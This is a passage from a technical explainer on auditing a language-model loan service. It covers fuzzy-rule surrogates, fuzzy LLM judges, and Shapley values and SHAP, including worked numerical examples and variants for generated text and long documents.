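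One collection held 51 comments by stroke patients about their rehabilitation exercises. Averaged over 30 runs, the rules put 64% to 70% of the comments in the right group, depending on the settings. The best set of rules reached 81%, but it had no rule for one of the four groups. Its Matthews correlation, a measure on which 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.56.

The rules did much worse on 50,000 film reviews, putting only 36% in the right group, with a correlation of 0.09. Gradient-boosted trees reached only 40% and 0.10, so the main problem was the four sentiment scores, which contain little information about how CLIP arranges film reviews. Average accuracy stayed below 50% even when the researchers used only a single review and the 1,000 nearest to it. They conclude that the method can work when the texts have a narrow enough range of themes, and that better rules would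 need more variables.

Fuzzy rules fitted to a language model need numerical inputs that somebody has to choose, so they can't include a factor nobody listed, such as the style of a loan request. A poor fit is at least a sign to the auditor that something is missing.

*Integrating large language models with explainable fuzzy inference systems* (2025) adds language models to a fuzzy system to interpret its rules for the reader. The system, LE-FIS, explains an image network that finds defects in steel. It generates fuzzy rules and membership functions automatically and tunes them with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best candidates so far. The study reports that the detector performs well and describes the explanations as trustworthy. However, good detection doesn't establish that the rules match the detector. That would require measuring how often the two agree, and a separate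 check that the prose matches the rules, because errors can enter at both steps.

A surrogate can have high fidelity and still miss the behaviour that the audit is meant to find. Suppose the loan model refuses applicants with heavy debts, and also refuses 40 applicants with light debts because they live in certain postcodes. A surrogate whose rules use only debt would match the model's decisions on 960 of 1,000 applications, a fidelity of 96%, but would leave out the effect of postcode. If 100 of the applicants live in those postcodes, fidelity among them is only 60%, so the auditor should measure fidelity separately for each group that matters.

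The learner can also make the opposite mistake. If people in those postcodes tend to have low incomes, it may produce a rule about income when the model was responding to the postcode. The surrogate then gives similar answers to the model but uses a different rule, much as FLARE could predict artificial data perfectly without finding the true rule.

A surrogate is best treated as a source of hypotheses about the model. If one of its rules is that low income leads to refusal, the auditor can raise the income on real applications, change nothing else and check whether the service's answer changes. If it does, the auditor has evidence from the service itself that its answers depend on income.

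### Fuzzy grades for vague qualities

An auditor may also want to know whether the loan service's stated reasons are misleading. Many evaluators now give such questions to a judge, a second language model that scores replies against written criteria. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) cites OpenAI's framework for detecting political bias in ChatGPT, in which a judge checks for problems such as one-sided coverage and assigns a bias score. Detailed criteria can settle which meaning of a word applies, but they don't always remove vagueness, where the meaning is clear but its boundary isn't. For instance, people may agree that a misleading reply is one that leaves out an important reason, but disagree about how important the reason has to be.

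The case for fuzzy logic is strongest here, since Zadeh designed fuzzy sets for classes without sharp boundaries. A grading rule might read "if the reply omits a major reason and sounds certain, then it is misleading". If a reply omits a major reason to degree 0.7 and sounds certain to degree 0.9, then under this rule it is misleading to degree 0.7. The lender can dispute each number separately, which is harder with a single verdict of "misleading".

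Degrees also preserve information that is lost when letters are only marked pass or fail. Suppose the lender updates its model and the average degree to which its letters are misleading rises from 0.2 to 0.4, with no letter above 0.5. An auditor who counts only the letters above 0.5 finds none before or after the update, and so misses the deterioration.

*LLM-as-a-Fuzzy-Judge* (2025) tested a grader of this type. The grader is a language model trained to assess medical students' conversations with simulated patients on four vague criteria: professionalism, medical relevance, ethical behaviour and contextual distraction. Its grades matched those of human experts more than 80% of the time on each criterion. The paper's stated limitations are its small dataset and the biases the grader may inherit from the underlying language model. The match rate also doesn't distinguish near misses from large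 errors, so an auditor would want to know how far apart the mismatched grades were. The grader was tested on students' conversations, so a lender would have to validate it again on refusal letters.

The decimal places can give a false impression of precision. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tested judges that compare replies for safety and found that superficial features of the text influenced their verdicts. The uncertainty this creates can be much wider than evaluators usually admit. A fuzzy scale doesn't correct this influence, because its rules use the judge's numbers as inputs. The auditor can test for the influence by rewording some replies without changing their content and having the judge grade them again.

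A grade describes the model's reply but doesn't explain why the model wrote it. An auditor can still use grades to test whether the reply depends on a particular input. For example, if changing only the applicant's postcode makes the stated reasons more misleading, the quality of the explanation depends on the postcode.

### What the research has measured

Dowlatshahi and Beiranvand organise their review around five questions: how researchers combine fuzzy logic with language models, whether it improves reasoning, whether it reduces hallucinations, how fuzzy measures evaluate outputs, and what makes the systems hard to run. None of these questions addresses whether an explanation matches what determined the language model's output. The review reports accuracy gains of 1.5% to 3%, but a fuzzy component can make a system more accurate without making the language model inside it any easier to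 explain.

Most of the reviewed systems run fuzzy rules alongside the language model. The review puts their number at 40 but lists 45, so its counts are approximate. It argues that if-then rules make decisions understandable to people. This is true of the part the rules compute, but if the language model supplies their inputs, how it produced those inputs remains hidden. For example, if a language model in a loan service rates an applicant as "reliable" to degree 0.3 and fuzzy rules compute the decision from that rating, an auditor can trace how the rules used the 0.3 but not how the model produced it.

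The evidence for the systems' performance is also uneven. In the review, 23 of the 70 studies did not compare their system with another method, and 42 used only their own datasets, which makes results hard to compare. Two of the measures the review describes concern explanations. Rule coverage counts how many fuzzy rules an input activates, and stability measures how well the system withstands changes in the input. A surrogate could score well on both while disagreeing with the language model, since neither measure uses the model's answers.

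## Shapley values: dividing an output among its inputs

A surrogate describes how a service treats many applicants, but an applicant who was refused usually wants to know how much their income, debts and postcode each counted towards that refusal. Shapley values provide an answer by dividing the output among the inputs. They come from cooperative game theory, which studies how people who earn something together might share it.

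Suppose the loan service reveals its probability of refusal, which is 0.80 for this applicant. The auditor picks a reference applicant with a good income, few debts and a different postcode, whose probability of refusal is 0.20. The auditor then submits every mixture of the two forms, taking some fields from the refused applicant and the rest from the reference applicant.

| Fields kept from the refused applicant | Probability of refusal |
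|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| Income | 0.30 |
| Debt | 0.40 |
| Postcode | 0.20 |
| Income and debt | 0.70 |
| Income and postcode | 0.40 |
| Debt and postcode | 0.50 |
| All three | 0.80 |

In game theory, the three fields are called players and each set of kept fields is a coalition. The value function, *v*, gives each coalition a number, here the probability of refusal. Together the three fields raise this probability by 0.60, and the problem is how to divide that increase among them.

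An auditor could credit each field with the drop in probability from replacing only that field on the full form (its leave-one-out score). Income would get 0.30, debt 0.40 and postcode 0.10, which adds up to 0.80, more than there is to share. *The Shapley Value*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, describes an extreme case in which a group earns 1 if everyone takes part and nothing otherwise. Every member is essential, so each could claim the whole 1.

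### Shapley's formula

The solution Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 amounts to adding the players one at a time, crediting each with the change it makes, and averaging each player's credit over all possible orders, of which there are six for three fields.

| Order of adding | Income | Debt | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, postcode | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Income, postcode, debt | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
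| Debt, income, postcode | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Debt, postcode, income | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Postcode, income, debt | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Postcode, debt, income | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.217 | 0.317 | 0.067 |

For *n* players, the Shapley value of player *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every coalition *S* that does not contain *i*, and |*S*| is the number of players in it. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. For the postcode, the formula gives 1/3 × 0 + 1/6 × 0.10 + 1/6 × 0.10 + 1/3 × 0.10, or about 0.067.

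Changing only the postcode leaves the reference applicant's probability at 0.20. The postcode adds 0.10 only when the refused applicant's income or debt is also on the form, so its whole score comes from interaction with those fields. The score alone doesn't show this, because a field that added 0.067 to every coalition would get the same score, though a lender would need a different remedy for it.

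Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, list four properties that together single out this formula:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total, in this case 0.60.
- Symmetry: two players that add the same amount to every coalition get equal shares.
- Null player: a player that never changes the value gets nothing.
- Linearity: if one game is the sum of two others, each player's share is the sum of its shares in those two. If a lender averages the probabilities from two models, for example, the Shapley values for the average are the averages of the values for each model.

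Sobolev's encyclopedia entry *Shapley value* gives only three axioms because Shapley's version of efficiency also covers null players. Shapley proved that the Shapley value is the only way of sharing that satisfies all three. The proof takes the value function as given, but most disputes about Shapley values in explainable AI concern how to choose that function.

### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that six existing explanation methods all describe an output as a sum:

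*g* = φ₀ + φ₁*z*₁ + … + φₙ*z*ₙ

Each *z*ᵢ is 1 if input *i* is present and 0 if it is absent. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one choice of scores meets three conditions. The sum must equal the model's output when every input is present, an absent input must get no credit, and an input's score must not fall if the model changes so that the input adds at least as much as before to every coalition. These scores are the Shapley values, so Lundberg and Lee named their approach SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations.

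For the refused applicant, φ₀ is 0.20 and the other three scores are the Shapley values. The sum equals the service's probability for the full form and for the reference applicant, but not for the mixtures. With only the postcode present, the sum is 0.267, but the service's probability is 0.20.

SHAP usually replaces the single reference applicant with a population. A coalition's value is then the model's average output when the coalition's inputs stay fixed and the others vary as they do in a dataset. An auditor can also measure something other than a probability. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that answer questions about images and may call a banana yellow even when the picture shows one of another colour. Its value function measures how far a coalition of words and image patches moves the model towards the answer it would give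 without the image.

The number of coalitions doubles with every extra input. Three inputs have 8 coalitions, but 20 have more than a million. Evaluating each coalition requires at least one call to a service whose replies may vary at random, so investigators estimate the Shapley values from a sample of coalitions.

Permutation sampling draws some orders at random and averages the changes. Mayer and Wüthrich's results imply that halving the typical error takes about four times as many samples. Using each order in reverse as well helps. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that a single order and its reverse give the exact Shapley values if inputs interact only in pairs. In the loan example, adding income, debt and postcode in that order and then in reverse gives scores of 0.20, 0.35 and 0.05, which are slightly off because all three fields also interact together.

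KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, turns the problem into a regression. It samples coalitions, records their values, and finds the scores that make the sum *g* fit those values best, while requiring an exact fit for the empty and full coalitions. A coalition of size *s* gets this weight, where C(*n*, *s*) is the number of coalitions of that size:

weight = (*n* − 1) / [ C(*n*, *s*) × *s* × (*n* − *s*) ]

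With ten inputs, a coalition of one input has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues explain that one input's effect is most visible in very small and very large coalitions. If the regression includes every coalition, it returns the exact Shapley values.

Lundberg and Lee found that KernelSHAP needed fewer model evaluations than earlier sampling methods for similar accuracy. However, *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) rates permutation sampling as close to the state of the art. Better estimators give an auditor more accurate Shapley values for the chosen value function, but they can't correct a poor choice of function.

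### From single cases to a ranking

SHAP values are local explanations. To get a global one, practitioners often average each input's absolute SHAP values over many cases and rank the inputs by the result. Like a surrogate's overall fidelity, this average can hide serious effects on a few people. If the postcode adds 0.50 to the probability of refusal for 4% of applicants and nothing for the rest, its average is only 0.02.

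An input can affect the output even if its average SHAP value is zero. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) constructed a function of two inputs in which the first affects the output but has a SHAP value of zero for every case in the data. The data points lie on a ring. SHAP combines one point's first input with another point's second input, and many of these combinations fall off the ring, where there are no real data. They chose the function's values there to cancel out the first input's score.

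Earlier work made an unfair model look fair by exploiting evaluations of the model on inputs outside the real data. A developer who expects a SHAP audit could therefore hide a model's use of postcodes.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the data separately before computing Shapley values, so that the average also covers unusual combinations of inputs. They prove that an input with a small average over the shuffled data has little effect on the model's predictions, and that this also holds for KernelSHAP. A large average is harder to interpret, because it may come from combinations that no real applicant has.

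### The choice of baseline

The baseline is whatever replaces the inputs that a coalition leaves out. In the loan example, it is the reference applicant. Suppose the auditor instead picks a reference applicant with the same income and debts as the original one but the refused applicant's postcode. The service, the refused applicant and the total of 0.60 stay the same, but income now gets 0.25 and debt 0.35. The postcode's share falls from 0.067 to 0 because swapping identical postcodes changes nothing, so an auditor who only compares applicants from the same postcode can't detect discrimination between postcodes.

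Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show how credit depends on the baseline, using a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. If the baseline is 0 for both inputs, each gets half the credit. If it is 1 for the first and 0 for the second, the second gets all of it. In their view, the two results answer different questions, because each compares the case with a different baseline.

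When the baseline is a population, the choice of population can change even the sign of a score. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) uses a model whose output is *x*₁ − *x*₂² and a person whose *x*₂ is 4. If *x*₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the population, the average of *x*₂² is 13. The person's *x*₂² is 16, so the score for *x*₂ is 13 − 16 = −3. If *x*₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 8, the average is 28 and the score is +12. In both cases, a small increase in the person's *x*₂ would lower the output at a rate of 8 per unit.

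SHAP explanations also depend on how a dataset records an input. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) gives the example of a person whom a model would reject for a loan. Age seemed important in the SHAP explanation when the data contained exact ages, but not when the researchers grouped ages into ranges, although both explanations matched the rejection. A lender could use such grouping to make age look unimportant.

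### Correlated inputs

Because income, debt and postcode are often correlated, it matters how the missing fields are filled in. The interventional method draws their values from the population regardless of the remaining fields, while the conditional method draws them only from people who match on those fields.

Suppose a model ignores postcodes and refuses low-income applicants with probability 0.80 and everyone else with probability 0.20. Half of all applicants have low incomes. Of these, 90% live in the north of the city, compared with 10% of the others. For a low-income applicant from the north, the interventional method assigns 0.30 to income and 0 to postcode.

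Under the conditional method, the postcode alone raises the expected probability of refusal from 0.50 to 0.74, because 90% of applicants from the north have low incomes. The scores become 0.18 for income and 0.12 for postcode. The postcode's score does not prove that the model uses postcodes.

The interventional method has the opposite weakness, because it can test the model on applicants who could not exist, such as one with a tiny income and an enormous mortgage. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) reports that some researchers criticize most algorithms for giving weight to such cases, while others consider conditioning misleading. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages but suggested treating inputs as independent to simplify the calculation, so "SHAP" can refer to either method.

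The interventional method is usually better for testing whether a model depends on a field, because it changes what is on the form without letting one field stand in for another. The conditional score shows how much a postcode reveals about the decision, for whatever reason, so it may help find proxies but can't establish that the model uses the postcode.

Correlation between inputs also makes rankings unstable. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) studied models retrained on the same data with a different random seed. When two inputs carry much the same information, the seed can determine which one the model relies on. In their credit model example, SHAP ranks income first in about half of 20 retrained versions and the debt-to-income ratio first in the rest. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

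One proposed remedy is to average the SHAP values of at least 25 retrained models and report inputs as tied when only chance separates them. An auditor can't retrain a rented language model, so this remedy isn't available. The model's ranking of inputs by SHAP value may still be right for the current version, but the auditor should not expect it to hold for the next one, even if the model's decisions barely change.

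### Why a score may not predict the effect of a change

Many people read a score of zero as a sign that changing the input would make no difference, and a positive score as a sign that raising the input would raise the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that neither reading is safe. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear:

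- A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline.
- A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up gradients between a baseline and the input.

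Models whose output depends only on income illustrate the main idea of the proof. For these models, the two conditions force income's score to be the output at the applicant's income minus the average output. Suppose two such models both refuse an applicant earning 28,000 with probability 0.50. In model A, the probability is the same for all incomes from 25,000 to 31,000. In model B, it falls steadily from 0.80 to 0.20 over that range. The probabilities at other incomes can be set so that both models refuse 40% of applicants on average, which gives income a score of 0.10 in both. But earning 2,000 more would leave the applicant's probability of refusal unchanged under model A and cut it to 0.30 under model B.

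Bilodeau and colleagues show that this is always possible. For any behaviour near the applicant and any score, there is a model with both. They express the consequence in terms of a test that uses the scores to decide whether a change in an input affects the output. Sensitivity is the probability that the test detects an effect, and specificity is the probability that it correctly reports no effect, each for the least favourable model. A coin toss has 0.5 of each, and a test that always reports an effect has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. For any test that relies on a complete and linear method:

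sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

The test therefore can't guarantee better results than guessing. The theorem applies when the input is continuous, or at least has more than a few values, and the baseline includes values outside the range in question. The type of model must also be flexible enough to behave differently in different regions, as neural networks are. This is a worst-case result, so an auditor who knows that a model is a simple weighted sum can rely on the scores. Caraker and colleagues mistakenly summarise the theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP has both.

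Real models might not be as difficult to explain as the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets, including one of credit approvals, and three image datasets. They tested how well each method could be used to predict whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME, which fits a simple model around one case, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but all the methods were close to guessing on the images.

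Scores can also mislead when inputs have only two values. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, give a small example, which looks like this when adapted to a loan model:

| Probability of refusal | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| High income | 0.90 | 0.10 |

If the four combinations are equally common, a low-income applicant from the north gets a Shapley value of 0 for income and 0.10 for postcode. But changing their postcode would have no effect, while changing their income would raise the probability of refusal to 0.90.

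Marques-Silva and colleagues attribute the problem to the value function. It averages over all four combinations, so the figures for high-income applicants affect the scores of someone with a low income. They would keep Shapley's formula but take the value function from logic, where an explanation is a set of inputs that guarantees the output. A low income by itself guarantees 0.70, so a value function that counts only such sets would give income all the credit.

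The alternative is to test a change directly, as an auditor would check a surrogate's rule. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a test that tries *n* random values of one input near its original value and reports an effect if any of them moves the output enough. The test raises no false alarms when the input has no effect, and it detects a real effect with probability:

1 − (1 − 2ε / *L*δ)ⁿ

Here ε is the smallest effect worth detecting, δ is the distance over which the input varies, and *L* is the fastest rate at which the output can change. Bounding this rate ensures that an effect can't be confined to a very narrow range of values. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and *L* = 1, five queries find the effect 92% of the time. The number of queries needed rises steeply when several inputs can vary together. For ten inputs, the researchers estimate about 20,000 queries for a detection rate above 90%.

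Direct queries do better because they measure the behaviour in question, while a Shapley value mixes it with the model's behaviour on other inputs. Nobody knows *L* for a language model, and postcodes don't lie on a scale, so an auditor of the loan service would swap in a random sample of postcodes. If one postcode in ten would change the decision, 30 swaps would include at least one such postcode about 96% of the time.

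### Credit and intervention

The best defence of Shapley values is that they assign credit, whereas these tests measure the effect of an intervention. Shapley's formula divides a total among players, and Mayer and Wüthrich call the shares "credits". The two results can differ and both be correct, as they are for the refused applicant's postcode. It gets 0.067 of the 0.60 increase in the probability of refusal, but replacing it with the reference postcode would lower the probability by 0.10, from 0.80 to 0.70.

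How responsibility for a decision is divided among the inputs can matter in an audit. Suppose an applicant has two unpaid debts, and the lender would refuse anyone with either of them. Deleting one debt from the form doesn't change the decision, so testing one deletion at a time suggests that neither debt mattered. Shapley values assign each debt half the responsibility for the refusal, which is a more sensible basis for a letter listing the reasons.

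*Explainable AI needs formalization* objects that Shapley values give credit to suppressors, inputs with no statistical link to the outcome. For example, last month's overtime may be unrelated to whether people repay loans, but a model could use it to correct an income figure that overtime has inflated. Crediting overtime is a problem for a researcher who wants to know what predicts repayment, but much less of a problem for an auditor who wants to know what the model uses, because the model does use overtime.

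The defence is weak because people who receive the scores tend to treat them as advice. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) tested whether such advice would work for a lending model. Monthly income appeared among the highlighted factors in 48.1% of SHAP explanations, but the refused applicant could have changed the decision by changing income alone in only 20.6% of those. For the share of available credit in use, the figures were 32.3% and 10.7%.

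A baseline that suits the question can narrow the gap. If the auditor uses similar applicants whom the service approved, the scores at least describe what separates a refusal from an approval. They still don't show what would happen if the applicant's circumstances changed. *CAS* (2026), which proposes a score for the effects of real interventions, points out that changing a factor can have a real effect even if that factor matters little to a model's predictions. Paying off a debt, for instance, may also raise a person's credit rating, and changing one field on the form would not capture that.

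The same gap can appear when investigators apply SHAP to the inside of a language model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used SHAP to rank internal features, which are patterns in a model's activations, and compared the rankings with the effects of intervening on those features. The two disagreed, but the study covered only one model, one layer and one task.

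An auditor who reports Shapley values should therefore state the value function and the baseline, and directly test any claim about what a change to the input would do. For a form with three fields, this test needs no extra queries, because the eight probabilities used to compute the values already include the results of replacing each field.

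## Shapley values for generated text

The Shapley values for the refused applicant relied on the loan service reporting its probability of refusal. But the service also writes a sentence of reasons, and other services write letters, summaries or computer code. Shapley's formula requires a number for every coalition, so an auditor who wants to explain a written reply has to choose a number to represent it. The auditor also has to decide which parts of the prompt count as players and what the model receives in place of the parts left out of a coalition. All three choices can change the scores.

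### Choosing the players

When the input is a form, the obvious players are its fields. A prompt that also contains instructions, a letter and several retrieved documents has no obvious division into players. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) points out that the sources receiving credit may be tokens, sentences or paragraphs, and they may cover all or only part of the input.

An early method, *TokenSHAP* (2024), treats every token as a player. It removes random sets of tokens, sends the shortened prompts to the model and estimates each token's Shapley value from how much the replies change. Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, object that programmers don't reason one token at a time. Their method, FeatureSHAP, treats longer segments as players, such as one requirement in a request for code. In their example,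 grouping 200 tokens into 8 segments reduces the number of coalitions from 2²⁰⁰ to 256. For models that process speech, Muszyński, Pozorski and Ganzha (2026), in *mllm-shap*, similarly group audio tokens by the sounds they represent.

FeatureSHAP uses a language model to split written requests into segments. Vitale and colleagues ran this step ten times on each request. On average, 86% of the runs produced the most common split, but only 20% did for the least stable request. Scores from two different splits are hard to compare because they apply to different segments.

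Large segments can also hide the factor an auditor is looking for. If the loan form's "applicant details" are a single player, its high score could come from the postcode, the name or the date of birth. The auditor should make the postcode a separate player, even if everything around it is grouped.

### The reply's own words as inputs

Each token that a language model writes becomes part of its input for the next one. For a prompt *x* and a reply *y*₁, …, *y*_T:

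P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*_T | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*_T₋₁)

Every generated token except the last is therefore both an output and an input. Suppose the loan service writes "Refuse, because the debts are too high". When it generates "debts", the word "Refuse" is already part of its input and makes a word like "debts" much more likely. An attribution method that explains "debts" may correctly give "Refuse" a high score. The form may still have mattered a lot, because it may have led the service to write "Refuse".

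*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy and measures how much of the attribution it could affect. The experiment used 120 factual questions, an open model that gave short answers, and Integrated Gradients rather than Shapley values. On average, the model's own earlier words received 29% of the total attribution, the question 25% and the system prompt 10%. The other 36% went to tokens that only mark the format of the conversation.

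Nguyen then held the generated words fixed, so that only prompt tokens could receive credit. This also changed how the prompt tokens ranked against each other. On average, only 56% of the top five were the same under both settings.

To avoid such confusion, Nguyen proposes that every set of scores come with an "attribution contract". It specifies which number the scores explain, what stays fixed, which output they concern, how the model generates text, and which parts of the input may receive credit. For the loan service, the contract might specify that the scores divide the log probability of the whole reply among the three fields, with the wording of the reply held fixed.

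The right way to set up the Shapley calculation depends on what the auditor wants to repair. If a summary contains an invented fact, high Shapley values for the summary's earlier words suggest a problem in how the model continues its own text, while high values for a passage in the source document suggest that the passage led to the error. Checking for both problems takes more than one set of scores.

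### Turning a reply into a number

If the auditor can obtain token probabilities, the usual number is the log probability of the original reply. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) defines it as a sum over the reply's tokens:

*v* = Σₜ log P(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

For each coalition, the auditor replaces *x* with the shortened prompt and calculates the probability of the same reply. Logarithms are practical because the probability of any exact long reply is tiny. They also make the size of an effect depend on the ratio between probabilities, so a rise from 0.001 to 0.01 counts as much as a rise from 0.1 to 1.

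For the refused applicant, using the logarithms of the eight probabilities of refusal lowers the postcode's share of the total from 11.1% to 9.4% and raises debt's share from 52.8% to 54.5%. The order of the three fields stays the same here, but it could change in other cases. In Nguyen's experiment, the rankings of prompt tokens based on probability and on log probability had an average correlation of only 0.47, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Those rankings came from gradients, so the figure for Shapley values could differ.

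Many services return only text, so the auditor has to generate a new reply for each coalition and compare it with the original. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) turns each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers, and measures the cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. TokenSHAP compares the words in the two replies, giving more weight to rare ones. FeatureSHAP uses one similarity measure for code and another for prose.

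Similarity between replies is a poor measure of whether the decision changed. "We can offer you this loan" and "We cannot offer you this loan" share nearly all their words, so a similarity score may barely register the difference. If removing the postcode leaves the refusal in place but changes how the model words its reasons, the postcode gets credit for the rewording. An auditor who cares about the decision can avoid both problems by scoring a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0. The average score over repeated replies estimates the probability of refusal. Similarity makes more sense when the auditor wants to explain the wording.

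### Replacing the missing text

FeatureSHAP removes a player in the simplest way, by deleting its text. Vitale and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting prompts may be unlike those the model normally receives. This could be a serious problem with loan forms. If the lending policy tells the model to refuse incomplete applications, deleting the income line will raise the probability of refusal whatever the income was.

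*TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) replaces each removed token with a padding token. This keeps the prompt the same length, but a prompt full of padding is also unusual. A third approach is to substitute neutral text. *Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026), a study of financial language, replaces "gross margin" with "figure" and "earnings" with "item", so that every coalition still reads as a sentence.

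Chen and Guo use two baselines for long company reports. They compare each report with an empty text to measure how much each section contributes to the model's assessment, and with the previous year's report to measure how much the changes in each section contribute. The baseline for the loan form could similarly be an average applicant or the same person's earlier application.

### When the same prompt gets different replies

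Shapley's formula assumes that each coalition has one value. A service with a temperature above zero can return a different reply each time, so the same coalition can have different values. Naudot and colleagues examined how this affects the properties that justify Shapley values.

Efficiency, the property that the scores add up to the total, no longer holds. Suppose a form has two fields, and the value is the similarity to the original reply. It is 0.20 with neither field, 0.50 with debt alone and 1.00 with both. With income alone it varies. The program needs this value twice, and gets 0.60 when it calculates the score for income and 0.40 when it calculates the score for debt:

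income = ½(0.60 − 0.20) + ½(1.00 − 0.50) = 0.45

debt = ½(0.50 − 0.20) + ½(1.00 − 0.40) = 0.45

The scores add up to 0.90, but the total to be divided was only 0.80. If the calculation used the same value for income alone both times, that value would cancel out in the sum.

A cache solves this by storing the first value for each coalition and reusing it. If the cache stores 0.60, income gets 0.45 and debt gets 0.35. If it stores 0.40, income gets 0.35 and debt gets 0.45. The total is 0.80 either way, but which field ranks higher depends on one random reply. Naudot and colleagues warn that caching can make a model look less random than it is.

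A cache also can't ensure that an irrelevant field gets a score of zero. Shapley values guarantee this only if adding the field leaves every stored value unchanged, and two random replies to equivalent prompts often differ. A sensible compromise is to store the average of several replies for each coalition and repeat the whole calculation to see how much the scores vary. The scores still add up, because each coalition has only one stored average.

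llmSHAP also offers a sliding window to reduce the number of coalitions. With a window of three, the program calculates Shapley values for fields 1 to 3 while keeping all the others on the form, then does the same for fields 2 to 4, and so on. Each field's score is the average of its Shapley values over the windows that contain it.

The window breaks both efficiency and symmetry, the property that equal contributors get equal scores. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with at least two unpaid debts, and an applicant has three. The form lists debt A, debt B, income and debt C, and income has no effect. The Shapley value of each debt is 1/3. With a window of two:

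- In the first window (debts A and B), debt C stays on the form, so either of the other debts is enough for a refusal. Debts A and B get 1/2 each.
- In the second window (debt B and income), debts A and C stay on the form and already ensure a refusal. Debt B gets 0.
- In the third window (income and debt C), debts A and B stay on the form, so debt C gets 0.

The averages are 1/2 for debt A, 1/4 for debt B and 0 for debt C, which add up to 3/4 instead of 1. Listing the same debts in another order would change their scores. Income correctly gets 0, because the window still guarantees that a player with no effect gets nothing.

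Naudot and colleagues compared these versions on GPT-4.1 mini at a temperature of 0.2. Each prompt listed a patient's symptoms, which served as the players, and asked for the most likely disease. They took the uncached Shapley values as the standard and measured how closely the other scores matched them. As the number of symptoms changed, the cached values matched most consistently, followed by the scores from a window of three and then the leave-one-out scores.

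This test shows which shortcuts stay close to the full calculation for one model and one kind of prompt. The full calculation, used as the standard, was subject to random variation, and the test didn't check whether it describes the model correctly.

### Calls per explanation

The amount of computation an explanation needs depends mainly on how many times the auditor must call the model. The table applies the formulas from Naudot and colleagues to forms with 10 and 20 fields, with one reply per call. The last row assumes that the program generates the reply to the full form only once.

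| Method | Calls for *n* fields | 10 fields | 20 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values without a cache | *n* × 2ⁿ | 10,240 | 20,971,520 |
| Shapley values with a cache | 2ⁿ | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| Sliding window of three | 8 × (*n* − 2) | 64 | 144 |
| Leave-one-out | *n* + 1 | 11 | 21 |

Averaging ten replies for each coalition multiplies these numbers by ten, so even with a cache, a form with ten fields would again need 10,240 calls. Computing exact Shapley values is realistic for a short form but not for one with 20 fields. For longer inputs, the auditor can sample random orders of the fields, as with ordinary SHAP. One hundred orders of 20 fields take about 2,000 calls. Each call takes more compute if the model writes out long reasoning before it answers.

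### Finding the passage that mattered in a long document

A lender's software might add a policy manual and the applicant's bank letters to the prompt. Such a prompt can contain thousands of tokens, but an auditor may only need to find the few passages that influenced the reply.

TextGenSHAP was an early attempt to compute Shapley values for generated text faster. It scores whole documents first, then the sentences in high-scoring documents, and finally the words in the best sentences. It also checks whether an altered prompt leads to an answer the model has already given, which is faster than generating the answer again word by word. With ten documents and 100 random orders, these steps cut the time for one explanation from 20.3 hours to 1.1 hours on the larger of two models, and from 12.3 hours to 10 minutes on the smaller one. The second shortcut requires control over the software that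 runs the model, so it would not help an auditor who can only send prompts to a rented service.

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, use a similar search that needs only a number for each reply. To find the *K* most important passages, the method:

1. Repeatedly halves the document until it has more than *K* groups of passages.
2. Calculates a score for each group, for example its Shapley value.
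3. Keeps the *K* groups with the highest scores and discards the rest.
4. Splits each remaining group in half and returns to step 2, until every group is a single passage.

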